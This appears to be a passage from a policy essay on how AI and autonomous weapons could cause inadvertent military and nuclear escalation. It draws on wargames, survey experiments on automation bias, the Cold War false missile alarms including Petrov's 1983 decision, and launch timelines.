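People can misread each other even when no machines are involved. In a wargame about disputed islands, described in the Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), the Chinese side deliberately avoided striking American forces, apparently to keep the United States out of the war, but didn't realize that another of its attacks was already enough to bring the Americans in. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, crossing China's own red line. According to the report, politics later overrode strategy when Japan tried to hit a Chinese aircraft carrier because it needed a political victory after its humiliation over the islands.

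The Chinese attack in this game was inadvertent escalation. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, defines this as crossing a threshold that the actor considers harmless but the other side considers significant. A drone that fires because of a software fault causes accidental escalation, since nobody meant it to fire. Johnson also describes "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes the escalation, for example by hacking a nuclear command network and making a rival look responsible.

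The categories can overlap, since a government that wrongly blames its rival for the hack may retaliate deliberately. Governments also have different thresholds. Herman Kahn, who imagined the Doomsday Machine, pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Johnson points out that states can skip rungs or climb back down, and argues that AI could add rungs and shortcuts, so that two governments disagree about how far a conflict has gone.

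Johnson takes his explanation of why this happens from the political scientist Barry Posen, who identified three main causes:

- The security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. It is worse when neither can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.
- The "fog of war", the confusion that comes from missing, late or contradictory information.
- Offensive military plans, which call for attacks that an enemy may take for something larger.

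Laird's example, set in the Baltic region in about 2030, involves all three. Russia has invaded, and NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO sees this as an ordinary part of driving the invaders out. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow may think NATO has begun to disarm it. The attack also destroys some of the radars Moscow would use to check whether this was true, and adds to the pressure on Moscow to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. Crewed aircraft could cause the same misunderstanding, but Laird expects autonomous weapons to deepen Russian fears because they would make such attacks more effective.

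### A wargame with machines on both sides

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, explored these problems in a wargame for their report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In their scenario China had become the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, published an account of the moves:

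1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI system that advised its commanders. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defenses to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
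3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their autonomous aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
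6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. She said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and changed the game.

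China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft fit Johnson's definition of inadvertent escalation. The attacks may have seemed safe to the Chinese players because nobody died. The Japanese and American players tolerated the loss of the cargo ship, but decided after losing the aircraft that China's behavior was unacceptable. Neither side had told the other how many machines it could destroy before the conflict became deadly.

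RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong also said that the machines escalated in ways the human players didn't expect and couldn't manage. But confusion is easier to see than speed in the sequence of moves. If a human commander had blockaded one port with one ship, perhaps as a mild warning, a diplomat could have explained the intent. The diplomat couldn't do that if a machine had recommended the blockade for reasons its own government didn't understand.

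RAND also considered how each side combined people and machines. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger. This should make escalation less likely, because someone can stop a bad decision and a mistake destroys equipment rather than killing people. China let AI direct crewed forces. Its machines made puzzling moves, and when the other side hit back, Chinese sailors died and China felt it had to retaliate. But the safer arrangement also left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which decided when to escalate.

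This was one exploratory game, and other players might have made different choices. It is useful for finding problems that planners had not thought of, but it can't show how often they would occur.

### Could an enemy see an autonomy setting?

RAND reported that players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. This is like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A fleet shows that it won't hesitate by setting its missile defenses to fire without human approval.

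A Chinese officer watching the exercise could count the American ships and detect their radars, but he would have trouble telling whether a sailor has to approve each shot, because a missile defense system looks much the same either way. He might learn the difference from how fast the system responded to an attack, but that would be too late. The Americans could announce the setting, but they could lie or change it a minute later.

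Even if China believed the announcement, it would have to work out what the message meant. It could mean that the ships would stay and defend themselves. It could also mean that they were about to attack and their commanders expected China to fire back. China's decision to do nothing in the game doesn't show which of these its players believed, or whether the setting influenced them at all.

Giving weapons more autonomy also makes it harder to promise restraint. A fleet commander can tell Beijing that he won't shoot at an aircraft that comes too close by mistake, but he can keep that promise only if his weapons can recognize the mistake or wait for his approval. A defensive system that fires only at incoming missiles poses less of this risk than one that can attack ships or aircraft.

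A crewed ship is a clearer signal because the enemy can see it and knows that sinking it would kill people whose government would be under pressure to respond. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones doing the same task. But it also found that allies and adversaries might not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment.

### When a machine takes restraint for weakness

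Laird also warns that autonomous weapons could misread an attempt to calm a conflict. Suppose two countries are fighting with drones, and one has been launching a hundred attacks a day. Its leader wants to negotiate, so she cuts the number to thirty and waits for a reply.

A human commander on the other side might see this as an invitation to talk. He might also suspect that she is running out of drones or preparing something bigger. He can ask his government whether it has received a message and hold back for a day while it finds out.

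His autonomous weapons, however, may be programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity. If so, they will treat fewer attacks as weaker resistance, advance into the gap and attack more targets. The leader who slowed down sees her enemy respond to restraint with an offensive, so she goes back to a hundred attacks a day or more. She may also be less willing to try again, even though the enemy's leader never rejected her offer and may not have known about it.

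Laird describes a similar mistake in the other direction. A government might move forces forward to show resolve, and the enemy's weapons might treat this only as preparation for an imminent attack. After its wargame, RAND similarly concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

A designer could tell the weapons to hold back whenever the enemy slows down, but then an enemy could fake a lull to repair its forces. A fake lull could fool people too, but they can also use information from outside the battle, such as a call from a foreign minister. A weapon can use that information only if someone links it to the source. A practical safeguard would be to let political leaders order all autonomous weapons to pause, provided the order could reach the weapons through enemy jamming. This would be hard to ensure, because militaries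 want autonomous weapons partly so that they can keep fighting when jamming cuts their communications.

Some researchers think machines would be less likely to overreact than Laird fears. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, argues that wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so a system trained on past data would tend to treat extra flights as routine and would be unlikely to predict war.

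How a warning system interprets an ambiguous signal depends on what its designers build it to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra surveillance flights come before an attack once in every 200 cases. A system that reports the most likely explanation will always classify the flights as routine. But if designers treat a missed attack as 1,000 times as bad as a needless alert, ignoring the flights has an expected harm of 1,000 ÷ 200, or 5, compared with just under 1 for raising an alert. A system built to minimize expected harm will therefore raise an alert every time, even though it correctly estimates that an attack is very unlikely. Military designers have obvious reasons to choose the second kind of system. Whether it is dangerous depends on whether the alert goes to an analyst or to a weapon.

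### When machines respond to each other

Two automated systems could escalate a conflict even if each makes only small errors in estimating the size of the other's attacks. Suppose each is programmed to answer every attack with one of equal size, but overestimates the enemy's attack by 10 percent. After 10 replies the attacks are about 2.6 times as large as at the start, and after 50 replies they are about 117 times as large.

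The same thing could happen to human commanders, but at one reply a day, 50 replies would take seven weeks, and somebody would probably notice that the fighting was growing for no good reason. At one reply a minute, they would take less than an hour. Speed lets many small errors build up before anyone can correct them, even though it doesn't by itself make each reply larger.

Financial markets have had a similar problem. Schwartz and Horowitz note that automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value within minutes. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt two countries at war in the same way.

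Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control, and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar". CNAS (2021), another American think tank, warns that if competition forced militaries to hand operations over to machines at that point, people could lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war. Laird adds that leaders would have less time to exchange messages and consider diplomatic ways out. He cites the political scientist Alexander George's point that commanders want military effectiveness while political leaders need to keep control of events. Acting faster than the enemy can decide is useful against a weak country, but against a nuclear power it may leave its leader no time to give in.

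Both arguments depend on governments accepting speeds they can't manage. *Algorithmic Stability* doubts that they will, arguing that no senior leader is likely to let an algorithm make every decision in a crisis. But leaders may keep the decision to go to war for themselves and still let ships, drones and cyber defenses respond to each other automatically. Those systems could kill people before a leader is asked to decide.

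### Does an unfamiliar AI make people escalate?

CSIS complained that warnings about AI and escalation came mostly from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames that were never meant as tests. In early 2023 it ran two games designed as an experiment, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power whose small ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple.

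CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. Both knew that Purple used AI in its military and government, but only one received intelligence about how capable the AI was. Purple's moves followed a script that the players didn't know about, so both groups faced the same escalating crisis.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green military advisers as well as Orange personnel. In the final round, Purple attacked much more widely, hitting Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

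| | Purple's AI capability known | Purple's AI capability unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest responses chosen in the first round | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-range responses chosen in the first round | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Military response in the final round | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attacks |

The groups did not differ significantly in how escalatory their first responses were on average, or in how they rated the risk that their later military responses would lead to nuclear war. Players in both groups combined diplomacy with other measures, and none relied on military force alone. CSIS concluded that AI was as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it.

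In the final round, players who didn't understand Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks, hoping to shock Purple into stopping. Those who did understand it chose limited strikes and talked about sending a signal to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders. A government that keeps its AI secret may therefore provoke a harder response once fighting starts. It may still have good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who understands the system can look for ways to fool it.

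Players also disagreed about whether to attack the networks that Purple's AI relied on. Some who knew its capabilities wanted to disrupt the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving worse advice. An attack could also stop Purple from noticing that Green had begun to show restraint.

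The experiment can't settle whether AI makes crises more dangerous. With only 29 players, a real difference could easily have been too small to detect. CSIS also had no group facing a rival without AI, so the experiment tested uncertainty about a rival's AI, not the effect of AI itself. Because Purple followed a script, it could not misread anything Green did.

### Are people calmer about losing a machine?

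Machines might also make a crisis safer, because a government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this with 28 people with military experience, split into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane. For four teams the plane was a remotely piloted Predator drone, and for the other three it was a similar aircraft with four people aboard, all of whom died.

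All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. Those four proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that had lost a crew.

The players' discussions suggest why. Members of the drone teams joked, and one group agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to discourage another attack, but thought a strike might start a larger fight. After the loss of a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams planned military missions to recover the bodies.

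Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot survived. The absence of a death therefore can't fully explain their restraint.

Governments have behaved in much the same way. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. These cases differ in more than whether anyone was aboard, but they are consistent with the experiments.

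Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame that leaders might be more willing to attack a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. Leaders may also send drones on missions they wouldn't risk with a crew. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that confrontations would therefore become more frequent but generally less intense.

The RAND wargame shows how such small confrontations might add up. The Japanese and American players sank a crewed submarine after losing an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could eventually bring a stronger response, but his own teams considered a single shootdown, so they never had to decide when to stop tolerating losses. They also worked as military planners, without the public pressure that a president would face.

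In these experiments, the drone was remotely controlled and was the target of the attack. The other government is in a very different position when an autonomous weapon kills its people by mistake. The weapon's owner might hope that this government would blame the software and accept an apology, and researchers have tested that possibility too.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved more retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. A government that apologizes for an accident involving its AI therefore can't count on being forgiven more easily than if an officer had made the mistake.

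A country that replaces its crews with autonomous weapons may therefore find its own losses easier to bear, while its mistakes may anger its enemy more. This matters especially when only one side has replaced its crews, because the other side's people can still be killed.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had. That caution could prevent a war based on a machine's error, but it could also lead experts to dismiss an accurate report that an enemy was pulling back, and miss a chance to pull back too.

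## Would the person watching the machine stop a mistake?

Governments that use machines to watch for missiles usually keep a person between the warning and the launch, and rely on that person to notice when the machine is wrong. In the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, people noticed the mistake and did not fire. But they had information that an officer in a future crisis might not have.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

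On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. William Odom was military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter.

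Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but that American satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at other command centers noticed problems with the warning within a minute, and an emergency conference judged it false less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters still took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

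Brown was defending his own department's system, and other records may be less reassuring. According to the National Security Archive's summary of those records, eight minutes after warning screens displayed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Officers in different command centers may have reached different conclusions, but if the summary is right, the correction was slower and more confused than Brown told Carter.

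Seven months later a different fault caused three more alarms. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, describes the most serious one. On June 3, 1980, a screen at the headquarters of the bomber force showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. The Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers installed a fix, but it missed the same error three days later, and the crews started their engines again.

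The fault was in a small computer that passed NORAD's data to other command centers. It should have sent a string of zeros, but it inserted 2s at random. Officers could see on the same boards that no satellite or radar had detected anything, so they suspected a false alarm from the start. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed any missiles.

During one of these alarms, Brzezinski came within a minute of calling Carter to report an attack. Odom had woken him to say that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. Odom then called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive follows a memoir that puts these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The June date fits the numbers on the screens a little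 better.

In both years, people caught the mistake because they could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Brown (1980) gave more credit to human judgment in general, and in *False Missile Alerts* he recommended telling anyone who asked that human safeguards would catch every false alert. But in his other June memo, he told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms didn't lead people to ignore a real one.

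### What Petrov's decision proves

In the early hours of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning center near Moscow when a siren sounded and a screen reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a separate group of operators had registered no missiles. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 security checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. He had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, not five. He reported a malfunction to army headquarters, and 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded, he knew he was right. Investigators eventually found that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors (Shuster,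 2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*).

This shows that an officer under great pressure can reject a computer's most confident warning, but not that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and the alarm also went automatically to higher headquarters. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, says that a main warning center had to check any alarm against other sensors before it reached the political leadership. The article is polemical and dismisses Petrov's fame as Western propaganda, but he clearly wasn't the last safeguard.

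Specialists disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done if every officer had confirmed the alarm. Some think they would have retaliated at once. Others argue that Soviet forces would have prepared to launch but waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The second view seems to conflict with Varfolomei Korobushin's claim that Moscow had time to launch before the first warhead landed, though leaders might still have chosen to wait.

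Petrov put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50, and told Shuster that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Another officer with the same doubts might have passed the warning on and let his superiors decide. Petrov thought his colleagues would have done so, because they were professional soldiers and he was the only one on his team with a civilian education.

None of these incidents involved a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but would have been wrong if missiles had been coming. The incidents therefore show that people can stop a false alarm, but not how well they can tell one from a real attack.

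### Why a crisis makes a false alarm convincing

How strongly an officer should believe an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. In this invented example, a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of occasions without an attack. The table compares a million occasions in a quiet period with a million in a crisis.

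| | Quiet period: 1 in 10,000 chance of attack | Crisis: 1 in 100 chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Alarms from real attacks | 99 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | 990 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 9% | About 91% |

The sensor is equally good in both columns. In the quiet period, an officer should assume that an alarm is probably false, but in the crisis the same alarm should nearly convince him that an attack is under way. An officer with this sensor would reach Petrov's 50-50 if he had put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 1,000 before the alarm.

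Brinkmanship makes warning officers more likely to believe a false alarm. A leader who puts bombers on alert to show resolve wants his rival to think that war has become more likely, and he may hope to frighten the rival into conceding. If he succeeds, he also raises the risk that the rival's officers will mistake a reflection off a cloud for an attack and that the rival will retaliate.

He can do this even if he does not intend to attack. The rival's estimate of 1 in 100 may be far too high. If the true chance is still 1 in 10,000, about 10 out of 11 alarms will be false, while the rival's officers think that 10 out of 11 are real.

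The history is roughly consistent with this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that American officers were skeptical of the 1979 alarm from the start, partly because tensions with Moscow were low. The National Security Archive describes relations as already strained, but the two countries weren't in a nuclear crisis. It also cites political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the alarm had come during a serious confrontation or a Soviet missile test.

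Precautions against a possible attack can alarm the other side. The bomber force started its engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so its planes could escape if the attack was real. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see such an alert on their own warning systems and react to it. An American defense official could not rule this out and said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. In a crisis, each government could take the other's precautions as confirmation of its own false alarm.

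A second sensor can undo much of this effect. If the crisis alarm has raised the chance of an attack to 91 percent and an equally good, independent sensor detects nothing, the chance falls back to about 9 percent. But if two screens get their data from the same faulty computer, their agreement adds no information. In June 1980, screens at several command centers showed missiles, and an officer who counted each screen as separate evidence would have become more certain of an attack that wasn't happening.

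### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to act on a wrong warning, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. In 2003 failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defense missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that the organization's usual practice had been to default to the automated settings. (This is Lauren Kahn, not the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn.)

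The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to rely on it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling officers to distrust their machines would therefore not be safe either.

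Horowitz and Kahn studied how people balance these errors by testing about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in harder rounds, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

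The researchers also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more also see its limits.

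Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, however, since the advice was sometimes right. The top of the curve also rests on only 25 participants, who correctly answered both questions about how AI works. The experiment supports the idea that a little knowledge makes people more willing to follow AI, but it doesn't show how much training an officer would need.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases and the comparison group in 9 percent. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the comparison group.

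The last two figures may exaggerate distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the 1,592 rounds they counted for the public are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice. Random advice should contradict only half of first answers. The researchers therefore seem to have counted people as rejecting the advice even when they were already right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer.

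The result for wrong advice is stronger. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the public. Military training may explain the differences between the groups, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common.

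An undergraduate thesis tested a situation closer to Petrov's. Its 113 participants judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 1 minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators and had to decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also received what they thought was an AI risk assessment. In the final crisis, the indicators suggested fairly low risk, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

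| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the final crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error earlier | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to about 11 people in the second group and three or four in each of the others. About two-thirds of participants reported no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same recommendation from a human adviser, so it is unclear whether some would have followed any adviser that had been right before.

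Still, the size of the effect is worrying because participants could see that the indicators didn't support the AI's recommendation. People who had seen the AI fail once seemed less likely to follow it. But the final crisis included only a false warning, so we can't tell whether the earlier failure made them better at judging the AI or just less willing to believe it. Brown worried about the second possibility in 1980.

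There is much less evidence about senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the American army and naval war colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues write that studies of this kind find that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views on how people should use and oversee it. These studies measure stated attitudes, however, and no experiment described here tested how generals or heads of government respond to a false nuclear warning.

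### What is approval worth in five minutes?

A person's approval is a useful safeguard only if that person might refuse for good reasons. An officer who sees only the machine's conclusion can ask whether an attack seems plausible, but in a tense crisis it usually will. He can't catch an error the way the officers did in 1979, by checking the satellites and radars.

Software that combines all sensor readings into one estimate could take away an officer's ability to compare them. Suppose the satellite readings indicate an attack but the radar readings don't. An officer who sees both can ask why they disagree, but one who sees only "attack: 91 percent" may not know that they do. After the June 1980 alarms, the Pentagon kept voice lines permanently open between its command centers so that officers could quickly identify a false display. An AI system would need a similar safeguard, such as showing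 the separate sensor readings beside its own assessment.

There is little time for this kind of checking. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and according to Brown, the officers in November 1979 needed almost six minutes to establish that the attack was false. A month before that alarm, Odom took a call at four in the morning about a missile supposedly launched off the coast of Oregon, which made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory, so the danger was greatest when the missiles seemed to come from nearby submarines.

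Adding a second person helps if the two judge separately. If 31 percent of people would accept a false recommendation, as in the thesis experiment, the chance that two randomly chosen people would both accept it is about 10 percent. But two officers who see the same screen, hear the same briefing and fear the same enemy will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that both accept it would be higher.

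Officers also have personal reasons to approve a warning. Petrov said that if he had passed the alarm up the chain of command, "nobody would have said a word against it". Dismissing a real attack would have made him responsible for a catastrophe. An officer who expects blame only for stopping a warning will tend to let it through, even if his approval is meant to be a safeguard.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that American officers can endorse such technologies without trusting them. In a nuclear crisis, an officer's signature would show only that he had followed the procedure. He might have found no reason to believe the warning.

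### Could AI give better warnings?

AI might still make the officer's job easier. Agahi describes how software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest faulty equipment. The second check might have flagged the random 2s in 1980. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections analysts might miss.

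More accurate warning systems would produce fewer false alarms but make each remaining one more convincing. Suppose AI cuts the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. In the crisis, false alarms fall from 990 to 99, but the chance that any given alarm is real rises from 91 to 99 percent. An officer therefore has more reason to believe every alarm, including the false ones.

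People may also stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer could use an AI warning system for years without seeing it fail and then have to recognize its first failure within minutes.

In the war against Iran, the American military used AI to speed up targeting. On February 28, 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. Analysts can investigate such a strike and change their procedures before the next one, but they might not have that chance after a mistaken nuclear launch.

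The lack of training data is harder to solve. Engineers can train software on many real missile tests and space launches, and a missile's exhaust looks much the same whatever it carries, so AI could become very good at telling whether an object is a missile. But there has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no real examples to train a system to recognize one across a whole warning network, possibly while an enemy is jamming some of the sensors.

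For the same reason, nobody can measure how often the system would detect such an attack. For a real system, a figure like the 99 percent in the example would have to come from simulations. Engineers could estimate the false-alarm rate from years of ordinary operation, but those years would include few or no nuclear crises, when both sides move forces in unusual ways and may interfere with each other's satellites. An officer therefore might not know how far to trust the software in a crisis, even if he knew it had worked well every day for a decade.

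## Does automation close the chance to limit damage and reward striking first?

Short missile flight times leave an officer only minutes to check a warning, and they also make it harder for a government to limit damage. A government can try to destroy enemy weapons before they launch, or to stop a war after the first shots, while both sides still have weapons they haven't fired. A machine that launches weapons by itself could prevent the enemy from destroying them first and prevent anyone from stopping the war early.

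Whether that makes a crisis safer depends partly on timing. A state that can no longer disarm its enemy has little reason to strike first, but one that expects to lose that ability soon may attack while it still can.

### A race of about thirty minutes

An attacker can destroy missiles on the ground only if its warheads arrive before the enemy fires. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives a flight time of around 30 minutes from Russia to the United States, and about half that for missiles launched from submarines near the American coast. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) worked out what American officials and crews would do in that time.

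| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An American satellite detects the heat of the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are in the threat |
| 4–10 | Officers reach the president and brief him on his options |
| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles while the president decides |
| 17–20 | The president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
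| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |
| 50–60 | American missile warheads strike Russia |

The last American missile leaves its silo just as the first Russian warhead arrives. Similarly, a declassified 1975 RAND report (National Security Archive, 2019) said that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

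Blair's schedule gives the president up to seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than 10 minutes, and Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows two or three at best. By any of these estimates, an attacker could destroy the missiles in their silos only if something delayed the Americans or if the attack came from nearby submarines. Warheads that took 15 minutes to arrive would land while the president was still listening to his advisers.

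Automation could remove the steps that involve the president, which take most of the time between minutes 4 and 18 in Blair's schedule. The remaining steps, from sending the order to firing the first missile, take about four minutes. A machine that gave the order at minute 4 could therefore launch the silo-based missiles between about minutes 8 and 13, before even a missile fired from a nearby submarine landed.

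But the machine would have to fire on satellite data alone, because the ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognized false alarms by checking one kind of sensor against another. Skipping that check accounts for most of the time automation could save. If the machine waited until minute 15 for the radars, the silos would empty between about minutes 19 and 24, only three minutes earlier than under human control.

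A dead hand can't save missiles in their silos, because it launches only after nuclear explosions and can fire only the missiles that survived. Automatic launch on warning could save missiles in their silos, but it acts before anyone knows whether any warheads are coming.

Neither system changes much for a country whose submarines can already retaliate. An attacker might still want to destroy that country's land-based missiles, because retaliation with fewer warheads would kill fewer people.

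### Stopping after the first shots

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. Lewis notes that officials tell a new president at his first nuclear briefing that he can't countermand a launch order, even if the warning that prompted it turns out to be false.

A war would still take longer than a single missile flight. In Blair's schedule, each American submarine fires one missile every 15 seconds, so a submarine with 20 missiles would need five minutes to launch them all. Bombers based in the United States wouldn't begin their attacks for 8 to 12 hours. Two governments that agreed to stop after the first hour could spare the bombers' targets, if they could still contact their forces.

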